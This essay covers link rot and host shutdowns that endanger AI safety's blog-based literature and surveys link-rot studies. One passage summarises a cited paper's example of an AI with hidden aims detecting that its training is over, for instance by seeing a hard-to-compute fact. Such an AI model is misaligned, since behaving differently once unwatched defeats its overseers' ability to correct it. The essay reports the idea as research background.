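# Link rot and defunct platforms in the online record of AI safety

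## How web pages disappear and why AI safety's history depends on them

Link rot occurs when a web address no longer leads to the page it once did. It does the most harm when the online version was the only one. AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, has a good deal of writing that was published only online. From the 2000s to the late 2010s, many of the field's central arguments appeared on blogs, forums and wikis run by individuals or small groups, not in the journals that libraries keep. Later papers cite those posts by web address. If the address fails, a reader may have no easy way to check what a post argued, when it appeared or who objected to it.

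Content drift occurs when a web address still works but the content it shows has changed. It is harder to notice than link rot because the reader sees no error message.

### From click to page

In November 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published "What does the universal prior actually look like?" on a WordPress blog. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on how a trained AI system might come to pursue a goal of its own, cites the post and gives its web address. The domain name in that address identifies the site, and the path, which in this case consists of the date and the words of the title, identifies the page.

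MDN's *How the web works*, a guide for web developers, describes what happens when someone clicks a link. The browser looks up the domain name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a kind of address book for the internet, and gets back the numerical address of a server. It then sends that server a request for the page. The server replies with a status code, a three-digit number that indicates the result of the request. A code of 200 means the request succeeded, and the page's files follow.

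Domain holders pay for a fixed term and have to renew. If they miss a renewal, according to DNSimple's *What Happens When a Domain Expires?*, the domain lookup typically stops working and the website stays down until they pay. The reader may get a browser message that the site cannot be found or, as the registrar Network Solutions describes, a parked page, which is a placeholder announcing that the domain has expired. Network Solutions gives the holder a grace period of up to 45 days, then a redemption period of typically 30 to 45 more, after which the name can go to auction or back on general sale.

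A domain's new owner can make an old link work again but show different content. *Is This a Good Title?* (2010), a paper on finding missing web pages, gives the example of a 2006 academic conference on hypertext, whose web address later displayed unrelated content. *Archiving URLs*, a long essay on Gwern.net, notes that some buyers are spammers who want the visitors that old links still bring. Christiano's WordPress blog did not carry this risk, since WordPress maintains its own domain. An author with a custom domain, a web name that the author owns but points at a hosting company, has to keep renewing it.

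If the lookup works, the browser next needs a running server. When a server permanently stops responding, the usual reason is that the host has closed. Typepad, a blogging service, shut down on 30 September 2025, and TechRadar's *Long beloved Typepad blogging platform is shutting down for good* (2025) reported that the company would permanently delete accounts, blogs and everything users had posted. A reader who follows a link to a closed host typically sees a connection error. A server that is down for maintenance often sends code 503 instead, and the page can be expected to return.

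Next the server has to find the page. If the author has deleted it, or renamed it so that the path no longer matches, the server sends code 404, "Not Found". Under the RFC Editor's *RFC 9110*, the standard that defines these codes, a 404 does not indicate whether the absence is temporary or permanent. A separate code, 410 or "Gone", exists for pages that the owner has removed for good, but owners don't have to use it. The standard also lets a server send a 404 to hide a page that it has. Someone reconstructing the history of a debate therefore can't tell from a 404 whether an author withdrew an argument or a technician reorganised some folders.

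A web address can change without breaking links if the owner sets up a redirect, a server instruction that sends visitors from the old address to the new one. Codes 301 and 308 indicate a permanent move, and 302 a temporary one. Redirects matter most in a migration, the transfer of a site's content to new software, a new host or a new domain, because a migration can change every path on the site at once. A permanent code is also a suggestion to software to replace the old address in links, but RFC 9110 notes that software usually ignores it. People rarely update the reference list of a published paper either, so the redirect has to keep working for as long as people read the paper.

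*Archiving URLs* observes that sites tend to maintain redirects for a while and then break them in some later change. When an owner abandons the old domain, all its redirects fail together. The essay advises treating redirects as "broken links in disguise" and updating the links while the new address is still known.

A careless redirect can also hide the loss. Some site owners send every outdated address to the home page, so a reader looking for an essay from 2009 lands there with no explanation. This is one form of soft 404, an error page or home page served with a code that tells software the request succeeded. A program that checks links by status code will therefore count the address as working. Google's *Farewell to soft 404s* (2008) asked site owners to stop the practice because it confused readers and search engines. Soft 404s can also be accidental, and Google lists a broken database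 connection and a missing script file among the causes.

The same check also fails to detect content drift. The unrelated material at the hypertext conference's address is an extreme case. Most drift is milder, such as a corrected paragraph or a changed title. Christiano probably retitled two of his posts, since blogging software commonly builds the path in an address from the first title, and these paths don't match the titles cited. *Risks from Learned Optimization* cites "What failure looks like" at an address whose path reads "more realistic tales of doom". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, cites "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment" at an address that has "AI control" in place of "AI alignment". The arguments may well be the same, but someone who searches for an old title could miss the post. The second address also preserves a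 small piece of the field's history, a change in what Christiano called the subject.

### Snapshots and the four states of a page

A snapshot is a web archive's dated copy of a page. The largest web archive is the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection. The address of each snapshot there includes the capture date and the original page's address.

When a page has many snapshots, *Archiving URLs* recommends repairing a dead link with the earliest, because later ones are more likely to show a botched redesign, a domain squatter's page or a redirect to the home page.

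Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* sorts pages by two facts, whether the address still works and whether an archive has a copy:

| | Held in a web archive | Held in no web archive |
|---|---|---|
| **Live on the web** | Preserved | Endangered |
| **Dead on the web** | Rescued | Vanished |

Endangered pages are the ones to worry about in advance, because anyone can still copy them. If nobody copies a page before its site closes, it becomes a vanished page.

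These labels are easy to apply to millions of addresses, but they are rough. The Internet Archive sorted a sample of 5.4 million addresses and classed about one in ten as vanished. It counted a page as live if the address returned status code 200, but soft 404s and pages that have drifted beyond recognition return that code too. It also looked for archived copies only in the Wayback Machine, so a page that survived only in a smaller archive would have counted as vanished. Even a "rescued" page may have a snapshot that shows only an error message.

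### Where the field published

In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues tried to collect the whole literature on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the outcomes people want. They gathered 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum (a curated discussion site), 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, and 582 entries from public wikis. They initially collected 707 papers from arXiv, where researchers post papers before journal publication.

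Those figures overstate the role of informal writing, because a short post counts as much as a long paper and because Kirchner and colleagues suspected they had missed recent arXiv papers. A classifier they trained to find more picked out another 4,621. The blog items still depended on a few small sites. All 1,326 came from 14 websites, several of which belonged to individuals, and 479 came from the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A bad migration of that site could have broken more than a third of the blog collection at once.

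Kirchner and colleagues found that applied research tended to go to arXiv and theoretical research to the Alignment Forum, and they identified work on the theoretical foundations of alignment as the historical origin of the field. The writing most exposed to link rot therefore includes much of what historians of the subject will want first. Authors cross-posted or announced a substantial share of their blog posts and reports on the Forum, which offers some protection. A cross-post provides a second copy, but an announcement may be only a link, which can stop working if the original page disappears.

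The Forum dates only from 2018, and older material appeared elsewhere, including on Overcoming Bias. According to its *About* page, that site began in November 2006 as a group blog, with most posts by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In late 2008 the two debated there, in a series of posts, whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind. A book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected the exchange, from Hanson's "AI Go Foom" onward, along with contributions by others such as Carl Shulman and James Miller. The debate would therefore survive the loss of the blog, but most posts from the period were never collected in a book.

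Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, from October 2008, comes from the same blog. It proposes measuring how powerful a mind or process is at achieving its goals by ranking all possible outcomes according to its preferences, then finding the fraction that rank at least as high as the outcome it achieved. A smaller fraction means greater power. A third example is Yudkowsky's "Optimization daemons", an entry on Arbital, a wiki that has since closed.

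*Risks from Learned Optimization* cites both pieces. Of its 35 references, 8 are blog, forum or wiki posts identified by web address, spread across seven domains. It also discusses at some length a report by K. Eric Drexler, which it links to on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that has also closed. The paper's argument relies on these references. For instance, one passage considers how an AI system with hidden aims might recognise that its training is over. The system could wait until it sees something too hard to compute during training, such as the factors of a particular enormous number, an example for which the paper cites a post by Christiano. If that post went missing, readers would lose whatever else Christiano had to say about the example.

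### Text, address and context

A dead link can mean the loss of a text, its address or its context. The text is lost when no public copy remains. The address is lost when the text still exists but the cited link no longer leads to it. Context is lost when the text survives without what surrounded it, such as the comments, the date, the images or the sources it linked to.

Documents whose web addresses have stopped working can often still be found elsewhere. *Is This a Good Title?* recounts a 2000 study by Lawrence and colleagues, who checked web addresses in computer science papers written between 1994 and 1999. Depending on the group of papers, between 23 and 53 percent of the addresses were invalid, but after a partly manual search, only 3 percent of the documents were still missing. *Is This a Good Title?* takes this as support for the view that information on the web is rarely lost and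 mostly moves. That seems right for documents a few years old by academics who were mostly still at work, but it is a weaker guide to a blog whose only author took it down fifteen years ago.

The result also shows why the four states in the table need careful reading. They describe addresses, so a page listed as vanished may have its full text on another site, and one listed as preserved may have lost all its comments before the first snapshot.

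*Measuring Optimization Power* is a milder case of this. A *SEQ RERUN* post, part of a series revisiting Yudkowsky's old essays, gives its original date as 27 October 2008. LessWrong, the community blog that now hosts the essay, did not exist until 2009, according to LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias* entry. Yudkowsky explains in *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his personal website, that he moved his old posts to LessWrong and set up forwarding from the old addresses. The text is safe, and GreaterWrong hosts a mirror, a second copy at another address. But *Risks from Learned Optimization* cites the essay with the year 2008 and a LessWrong address, so readers can't tell from the reference that it was written for a different blog with a different audience.

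Some of the discussion moved with the essay. On LessWrong's copy of *Measuring Optimization Power*, a commenter objects that a program can now play checkers perfectly, so by Yudkowsky's measure checkers would seem to require no optimization power. Anyone assessing the idea would want to see that objection. But readers of the rerun post were asked to comment there rather than in the original thread, so the responses are now in at least two places, and a snapshot of one page won't include those on the other.

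Pages can also carry slightly wrong dates. Yudkowsky's page about the move has a 2008 copyright notice, although it describes events of May 2009. Its last line lists the page's web address as one at a hosting company, which presumably once hosted it, but the page is now on Yudkowsky's domain.

Images and linked files can disappear from a page that is otherwise intact. The transport blog Human Transit never closed, but some of its early posts displayed photographs that its author had stored on Typepad. Those photographs disappeared when Typepad shut down. *Broken Links from the Typepad Shutdown* (2025) says that the author does not always have copies and may have to rewrite some posts to suit new pictures.

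## How fast links die

Two quite different samples suggest that about 40 percent of web pages from 2013 had disappeared about a decade later. Figures from other studies range from 5 to 72 percent, mostly because the studies sampled pages of different kinds and ages or used different tests for whether a page was dead.

### A million pages from 2013 to 2023

The first of those samples comes from the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, May 2024) reports on 999,989 addresses from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large part of the web. Common Crawl had collected roughly 91,000 of them in each year from 2013 to 2023. When the researchers tried every address in October and early November 2023, 25 percent of the pages were gone. Of the whole sample, 16 percent were missing from sites that still worked,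 and 9 percent were on domains that had stopped working.

| Year collected | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent dead in late 2023 | 38 | 35 | 31 | 30 | 26 | 31 | 32 | 27 | 22 | 15 | 8 |

The years show when Common Crawl collected a page, not when someone wrote it, so some pages in the 2013 sample may have been much older. The losses also don't rise steadily with age. Pages from 2018 and 2019 disappeared at a higher rate than pages from 2017, probably because each year's crawl covered a different mix of sites.

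Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as dead if its domain had no working DNS entry or if the server returned one of nine status codes (204, 400, 404, 410, 500, 501, 502, 503 or 523). They counted everything else as alive, including soft 404s, most timeouts and pages that denied access. They chose this strict test because many sites block automated visitors, and they retried failed pages a few days later with different browser details. The figures therefore probably understate the loss, though they may count a few live pages as dead, since a server may send code 503 during maintenance.

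The researchers also followed links from existing pages, which is closer to what someone reading an old blog post does. In a sample of 50,000 English-language Wikipedia articles, 11 percent of reference links were dead, and 54 percent of articles had at least one dead reference link. On news sites, 5 percent of links were dead and 23 percent of pages had at least one dead link. On US government sites, 6 percent of links were dead and 21 percent of pages had at least one. The page percentages for news and government sites are too low, because the researchers tested only half of the links on the news pages and a tenth of those on the government pages.

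Posts on Twitter, now called X, disappeared much faster. Of 4.8 million tweets posted in March and April 2023, 18 percent were no longer public by 15 June. In most of these cases, the whole account was no longer public. Six percent of all the tweets disappeared and later came back, so a tweet correctly reported as unavailable may later be public again.

### Why a constant rate misleads

People often turn figures like these into a yearly rate by assuming that the same share r of pages dies every year, so the fraction left after t years is (1 − r)^t. In the 2013 sample, 62 percent of pages were left after about ten years. Solving (1 − r)^10 = 0.62 gives a loss of about 4.7 percent a year. The half-life, the time for half the pages to die, is then 10 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.62, or about 14.5 years.

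The newer samples lost pages faster than this rate predicts. Pages in the 2023 sample had been crawled only about half a year before they were checked. At 4.7 percent a year, about 2 percent should have died, but 8 percent had. The 2022 sample should have lost about 7 percent but lost 15, and the 2021 sample should have lost about 11 percent but lost 22. Losses are slower among older pages, and the extra loss between the 2021 and 2013 samples is equivalent to only 2.8 percent a year.

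The likely reason is that the web contains both short-lived and long-lived pages. A job advert may last a few weeks, while an essay may stay online for as long as its host does. Suppose a sixth of pages die at 70 percent a year and the rest at 2.5 percent. The expected losses for the 2023, 2022, 2021 and 2013 samples would then be about 9, 17, 21 and 36 percent, close to the actual 8, 15, 22 and 38. Other mixtures would fit too. But if something like this is right, a page that has already lasted five years has a better chance of surviving than a typical new one, at least until its host closes.

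Links that people choose to save may die at a steadier rate. *Archiving URLs* quotes a 2014 report from Pinboard, a bookmarking service, that 17 percent of its three-year-old links and 25 percent of its five-year-old links were dead. These are losses of 6.0 and 5.6 percent a year. A reference in an AI safety paper is probably more like a bookmark than a random page from a crawl, since the paper's author thought it worth keeping.

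### A forecast for 2070

*Archiving URLs* also makes a long-range forecast. In March 2011 Gwern.net had about 2,200 external links, excluding those to Wikipedia, and its pseudonymous author, Gwern, was planning for the year 2070. At a loss of 3 percent a year, the lowest estimate in the essay, a link's chance of surviving those 59 years is 0.97^59, or a little over 16 percent, which would leave about 365 working links.

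Small changes in the rate have a large effect over such a long period. Losing 4.7 percent of links a year would leave only 6 percent of them, while losing 2.8 percent a year would leave 19 percent. The essay also includes a rate of 50 percent, which leaves no links, and suggests planning as if none will survive.

For the 3 percent case, the essay gives a likely range of 336 to 394 surviving links. This range is much too narrow because it comes from the binomial distribution, which assumes that each link survives or dies independently. Links to the same domain depend on the same owner, server and renewal fee, so they often die together. Suppose the 2,200 links went to 22 sites, with 100 links to each, and that every site either survived or disappeared as a whole. The expected number of surviving links would still be 365, but the likely range would be about 100 to 700.

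Shared failures are common. More than a third of the dead pages in the Pew sample were on domains that had stopped working. In *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, Macgregor and Davidson (2025) found that more than a fifth of European repositories, the online collections where universities and other institutions keep research papers and data, were dead. About 12,000 scholarly works had cited or used material in the dead repositories, at some 19,000 addresses that no longer work. Some of these repositories had moved to a new domain, but their owners hadn't set up proper redirects, so the old links broke.

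The same risk applies to the AI safety blog posts that Kirchner and colleagues collected, many of which came from MIRI's website. An average yearly rate is a poor guide to when links in that collection will fail, because most of them may work for fifteen years and then all stop working on the same day.

### Why the estimates differ

*Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher share of dead pages than the Pew study. The team, led from Old Dominion University, tested 27.3 million addresses that the Wayback Machine had first captured between 1996 and 2021, and found that 64.7 percent were dead in 2023. Age explains only part of the difference, since about 60 percent of the addresses first captured from 2012 onwards were dead, compared with 22 to 38 percent in the Pew samples from 2013 to 2021.

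One reason is that the two studies tested links differently. Garg and colleagues counted an address as alive only if it returned a success code after any redirects, so they counted refused visits and timeouts as dead. The Pew researchers usually counted these as alive.

Redirects make the result less certain. On a first pass in June 2023, only 15 percent of addresses worked directly and another 40 percent redirected. Many of these redirects were trivial, such as a switch from http to https. But about 3.5 million led to a different address, and Garg and colleagues note that one could count all of these as dead. Doing so could lower the share of live addresses by as much as 13 percentage points. Some redirects were useless to a reader, such as those from 489 addresses in the sample that led to the same YouTube video, a copy of the song used for "Rickrolling".

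The measured rate of link rot also depends on the sample. For *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine*, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) started with every 6,000th line of the archive's index. They then removed some addresses from popular domains such as Yahoo and Twitter, and some of the many domains with only one address. They don't claim that the result represents the whole web, and they doubt that any sample could. The Wayback Machine had no snapshot with a success code for 11 percent of the sample, so some of these "dead" pages may have been typing errors or broken links from the start.

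The same study reports a median lifespan of 2.3 years, but that figure covers only 7.4 million addresses that were already dead, so it isn't the median for all addresses. Among the dead addresses, home pages had lasted a median of 8.8 years and deeper pages, such as individual articles, 1.3 years. For home pages first captured between 2012 and 2021, the median was 2.6 years. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because a page that first appeared in 2018 and was dead by 2023 can't have lasted more than five years.

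In CJR's *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks*, John Bowers, Clare Stanton and Jonathan Zittrain describe a test of links in New York Times articles from 1996 to mid-2019. Of about 1.6 million links to specific pages on other sites, rather than home pages, a quarter were dead, including 6 percent of those from 2018, 43 percent from 2008 and 72 percent from 1998. The low figure for 2018 fits the idea that links chosen by a writer avoid much of the early loss seen in a random crawl.

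The researchers also checked 4,500 of the working links by hand and found that 13 percent no longer showed what the article had referred to. One link, from a 2008 article about a New York City Council member, now leads to the page of whoever holds the seat. If the same proportion applies to all the working links, content drift raises the total loss from 25 percent to about 35 percent. Drift was more common among older links, affecting 25 percent of the working ones from 2009.

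The Internet Archive didn't have the original list of links, so it built its own from Times pages published in 2013. Of about 88,000 links to other sites, 40 percent were dead, about the same share as in another sample of links from that year.

The best-known figure for scholarly writing is "one in five", from Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014), in *Scholarly Context Not Found*. It is a proportion of articles, though Macgregor and Davidson describe it as a rate of dead links. Klein and Van de Sompel (2015), in *Reference rot in web-based scholarly communication*, explain that an article counts if even one of its web references is dead or has no snapshot from within 14 days of publication, so the figure includes articles whose links all work. About 75 percent of the references had no such snapshot. Among articles from 2012 with any web references, 70 percent counted as affected. The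 overall figure is only 20 percent because most articles had no web references.

The study's figures for dead links alone are more useful here. They come from tests of about a million links to blogs, project websites and other pages outside the journal system. For articles published in 2012, 13 percent of these links were dead in arXiv papers, 22 percent in Elsevier journals and 14 percent in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. For articles from 2005, the figures were 18, 41 and 36 percent. The arXiv papers are the closest match to AI safety papers, although they also covered physics and mathematics.

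In *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) manually opened the code and data links in 1,487 conference papers from software engineering, another nearby field. They found that 4.8 percent of the links were dead in papers from 2022, and 29.8 percent in papers from 2017. Only 6.4 percent of links to GitHub, where programmers share code, were dead, as were 7.1 percent of links to Zenodo, a research archive. Links to other places, such as researchers' own home pages, must have died considerably more often.

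Some very high figures include more than dead links. Stox (2024), in *At Least 66.5% of Links to Sites in the Last 9 Years*, used data from Ahrefs, which sells tools for improving search rankings. Website owners who use such tools want to know whether other sites still link to theirs, so the 66.5 percent includes links that someone deleted from a page that still exists, even if the page they pointed to still works. Such deletions made up about a third of the lost links.

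*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) gives a turnover of about 27 percent a year for German university websites. At that rate, 4 percent of addresses would be left after ten years. But the estimate comes from comparing crawls that found pages by following links, so a page can drop out because nothing links to it any more, even though its address still works.

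| Study | What the researchers tested | What counted as dead | Share dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | 1 million pages from Common Crawl, 2013–2023 | Nine status codes or no DNS entry | 25% |
| Garg and colleagues | 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine, 1996–2021 | Anything except a success code after redirects | 65% |
| CJR | 1.6 million links in the New York Times, 1996–2019 | A page that was removed or unreachable | 25% |
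| Klein and colleagues | 1 million links in scholarly articles, 1997–2012 | No success code in two attempts | 13–22% for 2012 articles |
| Liu and colleagues | Code and data links in 1,487 papers, 2017–2022 | A link that failed when a person opened it | 4.8% for 2022, 29.8% for 2017 |
| Stox | Links to 2.1 million websites since 2013 | A link no longer found on the page that had carried it | 66.5% |

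### Errors in link checking

Automated checks miss some dead pages. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026), a paper on how AI agents fetch web pages, cites earlier work by Bar-Yossef and colleagues in which about 29 percent of dead links were soft 404s, which return a success code even though the page is gone. A check that relies on status codes would find only the other 71 percent. If the same proportion applied to the Pew sample, the true loss would be about 35 percent, not 25. The proportion may well be different today, so this is only a rough estimate.

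Automated checks also report live pages as dead, because many sites try to block bots. For *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular websites with four browser setups. Sites blocked 15 percent of visits from Chromium running without a visible window, a common setup for automated browsing, and about 7 percent from the others. Sites using Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, blocked 37 percent of visits, while sites using some other providers blocked none. A checker may therefore wrongly report a whole group of sites as dead because they share a provider.

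These false positives can be numerous. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses that AI models had cited. In one experiment, between 6.6 and 17 percent of addresses returned code 403, which means the server refused the request. When they opened such addresses in a real browser, 99.7 percent were live. Of 600 sampled addresses that gave other unclear results, 89 percent were live or merely blocked. A checker that counts every failed request as a dead link could easily double the apparent rate of link rot.

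Rao and colleagues also show how a vanished page can damage the reputation of whoever cites it. Their checking tool labels an address as probably invented by an AI if it returns a 404 and the Wayback Machine has no snapshot. They acknowledge that a real page would get the same label if no archive had ever captured it. An accurate citation to a small, long-closed AI safety blog could therefore look like a fabrication.

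### Counts for AI safety's own sites

There is little evidence on how fast links die on the sites that AI safety researchers read and cite. In *Archiving your own internet* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger croissanthology compared dead links on Gwern.net with those on Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that many people in the field read. Opus 4.7, an Anthropic AI model, built a website for the comparison. According to croissanthology, links on Slate Star Codex had rotted "an order of magnitude" more, or about tenfold. The post doesn't give the number of links or explain how the model decided that a link was dead.

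Scott Alexander's essay "In Favor of Niceness, Community and Civilization" answers a Facebook post quote by quote. The Facebook post is gone, and a page that had preserved part of it now returns a 404 error. Readers can still see the passages Alexander quoted, but they can't check what he left out.

croissanthology attributes the gap to how the two authors work. Gwern spends years on some essays and maintains them, while Alexander wrote quickly, between hospital appointments, and rarely rereads old posts. That is plausible, but it means the comparison says more about maintenance than about how long pages last. Gwern.net replaces many of its external links with copies on its own server. If the model followed the links as they appear on the site, it would often have tested Gwern's copy and not the original page.

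Many sites now block scrapers, programs that collect pages automatically. A reader of the post also objected that Tumblr, a blogging platform, can look to a simple scraper as if it no longer exists. Some of the links on Slate Star Codex that were counted as dead may therefore work in a browser.

Blocking alone probably can't explain a tenfold gap. If it affected both sites equally, it would make the gap look smaller. Suppose the true shares of dead links were 30 and 3 percent, and blocking made a tenth of the live links on each site look dead. The measured shares would be 37 and about 13 percent, a ratio of less than three. Blocking could widen the gap only if it affected Slate Star Codex more, which is possible if Alexander linked more often to social media or if the model tested Gwern's local copies.

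The age of the links could matter too. In the New York Times study, 36 percent of links in the Sports section were dead, compared with 13 percent in The Upshot, a data journalism section, but the Sports links were on average more than twice as old. The researchers therefore calculated a separate measure that allowed for age. On that measure, the best and worst of the large sections were only about 17 percent below and above the paper's average. Nothing in croissanthology's post indicates a similar adjustment.

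No other count has turned up for LessWrong, the related Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, or the reference lists of AI safety papers, though one may exist. The general studies allow only a crude guess. At 4.7 percent a year, about two of the eight blog, forum and wiki posts cited in *Risks from Learned Optimization* would have disappeared from their original addresses between 2019 and 2026. But whether each link still works depends mainly on what its domain's owner decided to do.

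## Blogs that lapse or change hosts

The address of a blog post usually depends on both the author and the company that hosts the blog, and either can break it without meaning to. It can stop working if the author stops paying for the domain or moves to another host, or if the host closes or changes the format of its addresses. How much of the blog then survives depends largely on the export file, a copy of the blog that many hosts let the author download.

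### What an export file saves

A lapsed domain does the least damage to the text. On a service such as Substack or Medium, the posts stay on the host's server, and the author can still export them and publish them under another domain name, though an author who has lost interest or died won't do so. The text of a blog on a rented server is at greater risk, because someone who has stopped paying for the domain has often stopped paying for the server too.

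If the host closes, the author has to download the export file before the deadline. A typical file contains the titles, dates and text of the posts, and often the comments. It usually leaves out images, because the text holds only their addresses on the old server. The images may still appear after a move, then disappear when the host switches that server off. Ratings, tag pages and sidebars are features of the old software and often have no equivalent in the new one. Even if the file lists every old address, only whoever controls the old domain can make those addresses work.

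When an author moves by choice, both sites can run side by side and the losses can be small. *Blog move has landed* (2008) describes one such move, from Blogger to WordPress. The author imported every post and set up a redirect for each, but could not redirect the RSS feed, which reading software checks for new posts. The import dropped commenters' email and web addresses, so readers could no longer click through to a commenter's own site. The new address didn't last either, and the post is now on another domain.

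Some authors change hosts because their blogs keep going down. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander told readers that his blog went down "annoyingly often" and asked whether someone with technical skills would host it. After repeated outages at his previous host, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted an offer from the makers of WordPress to run his blog for free. A reader complained that the move had broken a script for linking comment numbers. The reader called this easy to fix, but people use comment numbers to cite particular remarks in long threads.

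When a host changes its address format, the blog's author exports nothing and may not notice. If the new format applies only to new posts, existing links still work. If the host also changes the addresses of old posts, it has to forward every old address, and the author depends on it to keep doing so.

### The closure of Typepad

Typepad stopped accepting new customers around 2020 but kept hosting existing ones. In March 2025, according to Engadget's *Early blogging service Typepad is shutting down for good*, it told a customer it had no plans to change that. On 28 August it announced that it would close on 30 September, giving authors 33 days' notice. BetaNews' *Typepad is closing down, move fast to save your content!* (2025) notes that the company gave no details of its reasons.

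Until the deadline, authors could download each blog as a single text file in a format that WordPress can read, according to the company's instructions, quoted in *Typepad Shutting Down* (2025). After that, nobody could export anything. According to the developer's blog Burningbird, the file held the writing, comments and metadata such as dates. A commenter on *Typepad Shutting Down* warned that it left out images and PDFs, which authors had to download one at a time before editing the links in their posts. The commenter was abandoning some old blogs and redirecting their visitors to the Wayback Machine.

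The Wayback Machine may also hold missing images. The transport blog Human Transit lost the photographs its author had stored on Typepad, and a reader replying to *Broken Links from the Typepad Shutdown* suggested looking for them in the Wayback Machine and copying them back.

Hosting companies helped some authors move their blogs when Typepad shut down. By the deadline, 3,684 blogs had moved to WordPress.com, according to a company notice that Allen reposted in *When Typepad Shut Down, We Helped 3,684 Blogs Find a New Home*. Some of these blogs had more than 3,400 posts, and some had nearly 10,000 comments. LawNext's *As Typepad Shuts Down, LexBlog Launches Rescue Operation* (2025) reports that LexBlog, which hosts legal blogs, set out to save nearly 600,000 posts. They included some 224,000 posts from 51 blogs in a network of law professors, but only 16 of those blogs moved to LexBlog's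 platform. All these figures count only the blogs that somebody saved, so they don't show how many Typepad blogs disappeared.

Even a blog that moved in time could lose its internal links. Leiter Reports, a philosophy blog that began in 2003, moved to WordPress with its old posts, but the links between those posts still led to Typepad. The blog's *Finding older posts, now that the Typepad links are broken* (2025) advises readers to use the search box. This works, but a search for a well-known poll on the most important Western philosophers also brings up later posts with dead links to the poll, and the reader has to scroll past them to find the original.

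Typepad's addresses made such links harder to repair. In the Smart Bear post *Squarespace*, a former Typepad user complains that the addresses included only the first 15 characters of a title. If the new host builds its addresses from the full title, a simple find-and-replace can't convert the old ones, so someone has to match the posts by title and date.

Typepad was a large, old host, but smaller ones close often. Archive Team's *Deathwatch*, a running list of sites about to shut down, includes several blog hosts with closing dates in 2026. Sapo, in Portugal, was due to discontinue its blogs on 30 June. NoBlogs was due to close in September, following US government sanctions, and Pillowfort on 4 December. Listed is due to shut down on 31 December, along with every blog on it. The website builder Weebly is withdrawing from 67 countries while staying open elsewhere, so whether a blog survives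 can depend on its author's country. Weebly took sites in those countries offline in late September, and their owners have until 26 December to export them.

### What a custom domain protects

The law blog Inverse Condemnation was also on Typepad, but it had its own domain, so readers could find it at the same address after it moved to LexBlog (Inverse Condemnation, 2025). An author with a custom domain can point it at a new host within hours and set up redirects there for individual posts. Once a host has closed, authors whose blogs had addresses on its domain can't do either.

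A custom domain doesn't protect the rest of the address, because the host decides how to build the path. On Substack the path is the letter p followed by a shortened title. It contains no date, so a dead Substack link gives a reader less information than a dead WordPress link, which often includes the year and month. If two posts would have the same path, Substack seems to add a few characters to tell them apart. Two of Alexander's posts titled "Ontology of Psychiatric Conditions" have paths ending in 34e and 653.

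Medium ends each URL path with a long code of letters and digits that identifies the post. The words before the code are mainly for readers, so Christiano could change a title from "AI control" to "AI alignment" without breaking the link, and the old words are still in the address.

Christiano published that post on Medium under a custom domain, ai-alignment.com. If he stopped renewing the domain, every citation of his posts there would fail, even though Medium still had the text. A reader who knew about the code could try it with Medium's own domain. DeepMind's safety researchers have instead used an address that belongs to Medium, so they have no domain to renew, but they can't take the address with them if they leave. Medium has put the account name in such addresses either after an @ sign or in front of its own domain. Since the code is the same in both forms, Medium can forward readers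 from one to the other.

Authors who adopt a custom domain on Substack usually keep the old address too. Knowledge Problem's *Some quick housekeeping* says that the blog's original Substack address will continue to work. The old address is useful if the custom domain later lapses, but hosts commonly redirect it to the custom domain. Visitors may therefore still end up at the dead domain unless the author changes the redirect setting.

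An author can also replace one custom domain with another. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Gwern has had the same path on two domains, one with Patel's full name and one with only his first name. The older links will work as long as he pays for both domains. He has little reason to check whether anybody still uses the older one, and he could easily ignore a renewal notice for a domain that appears to do nothing.

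### Overcoming Bias

Overcoming Bias has kept its domain through at least two changes of software, so it is a good case for checking what can break on a blog even when its domain stays the same. The changes affected the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, one of the main early arguments about AI.

The blog's addresses preserve a rough record of its moves:

| Date or type of post | Example of a path | How it was built |
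|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | `2007/06/against_free_th.html` | Date and 15 characters, with underscores |
| November 2008 | `2008/11/friendliness-fa.html` | Date and 15 characters, with hyphens |
| April 2009 | `2009/04/less-wrong-progress-report.html` | Date and a longer title |
| Old post, on Substack | `p/even-when-contrhtml` | Letter p and the old ending, without its dot |
| New post, on Substack | `p/elite-confidence` | Letter p and the title |

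The 15-character limit matches Typepad's, so the blog probably started there. By September 2007, the URLs of new posts had hyphens where earlier ones had underscores, apparently because the host changed its format. The change didn't break existing links, because older posts kept their underscores.

The limit on address length was gone by April 2009. This is consistent with *Robin Hanson*, a page on the prediction-market blog Midas Oracle, which describes Hanson's site as running on WordPress after his split with Yudkowsky. The move to WordPress therefore probably happened between November 2008 and April 2009. New posts had longer addresses, but old posts kept their shortened ones, so readers could still use the addresses printed in a book published in 2013.

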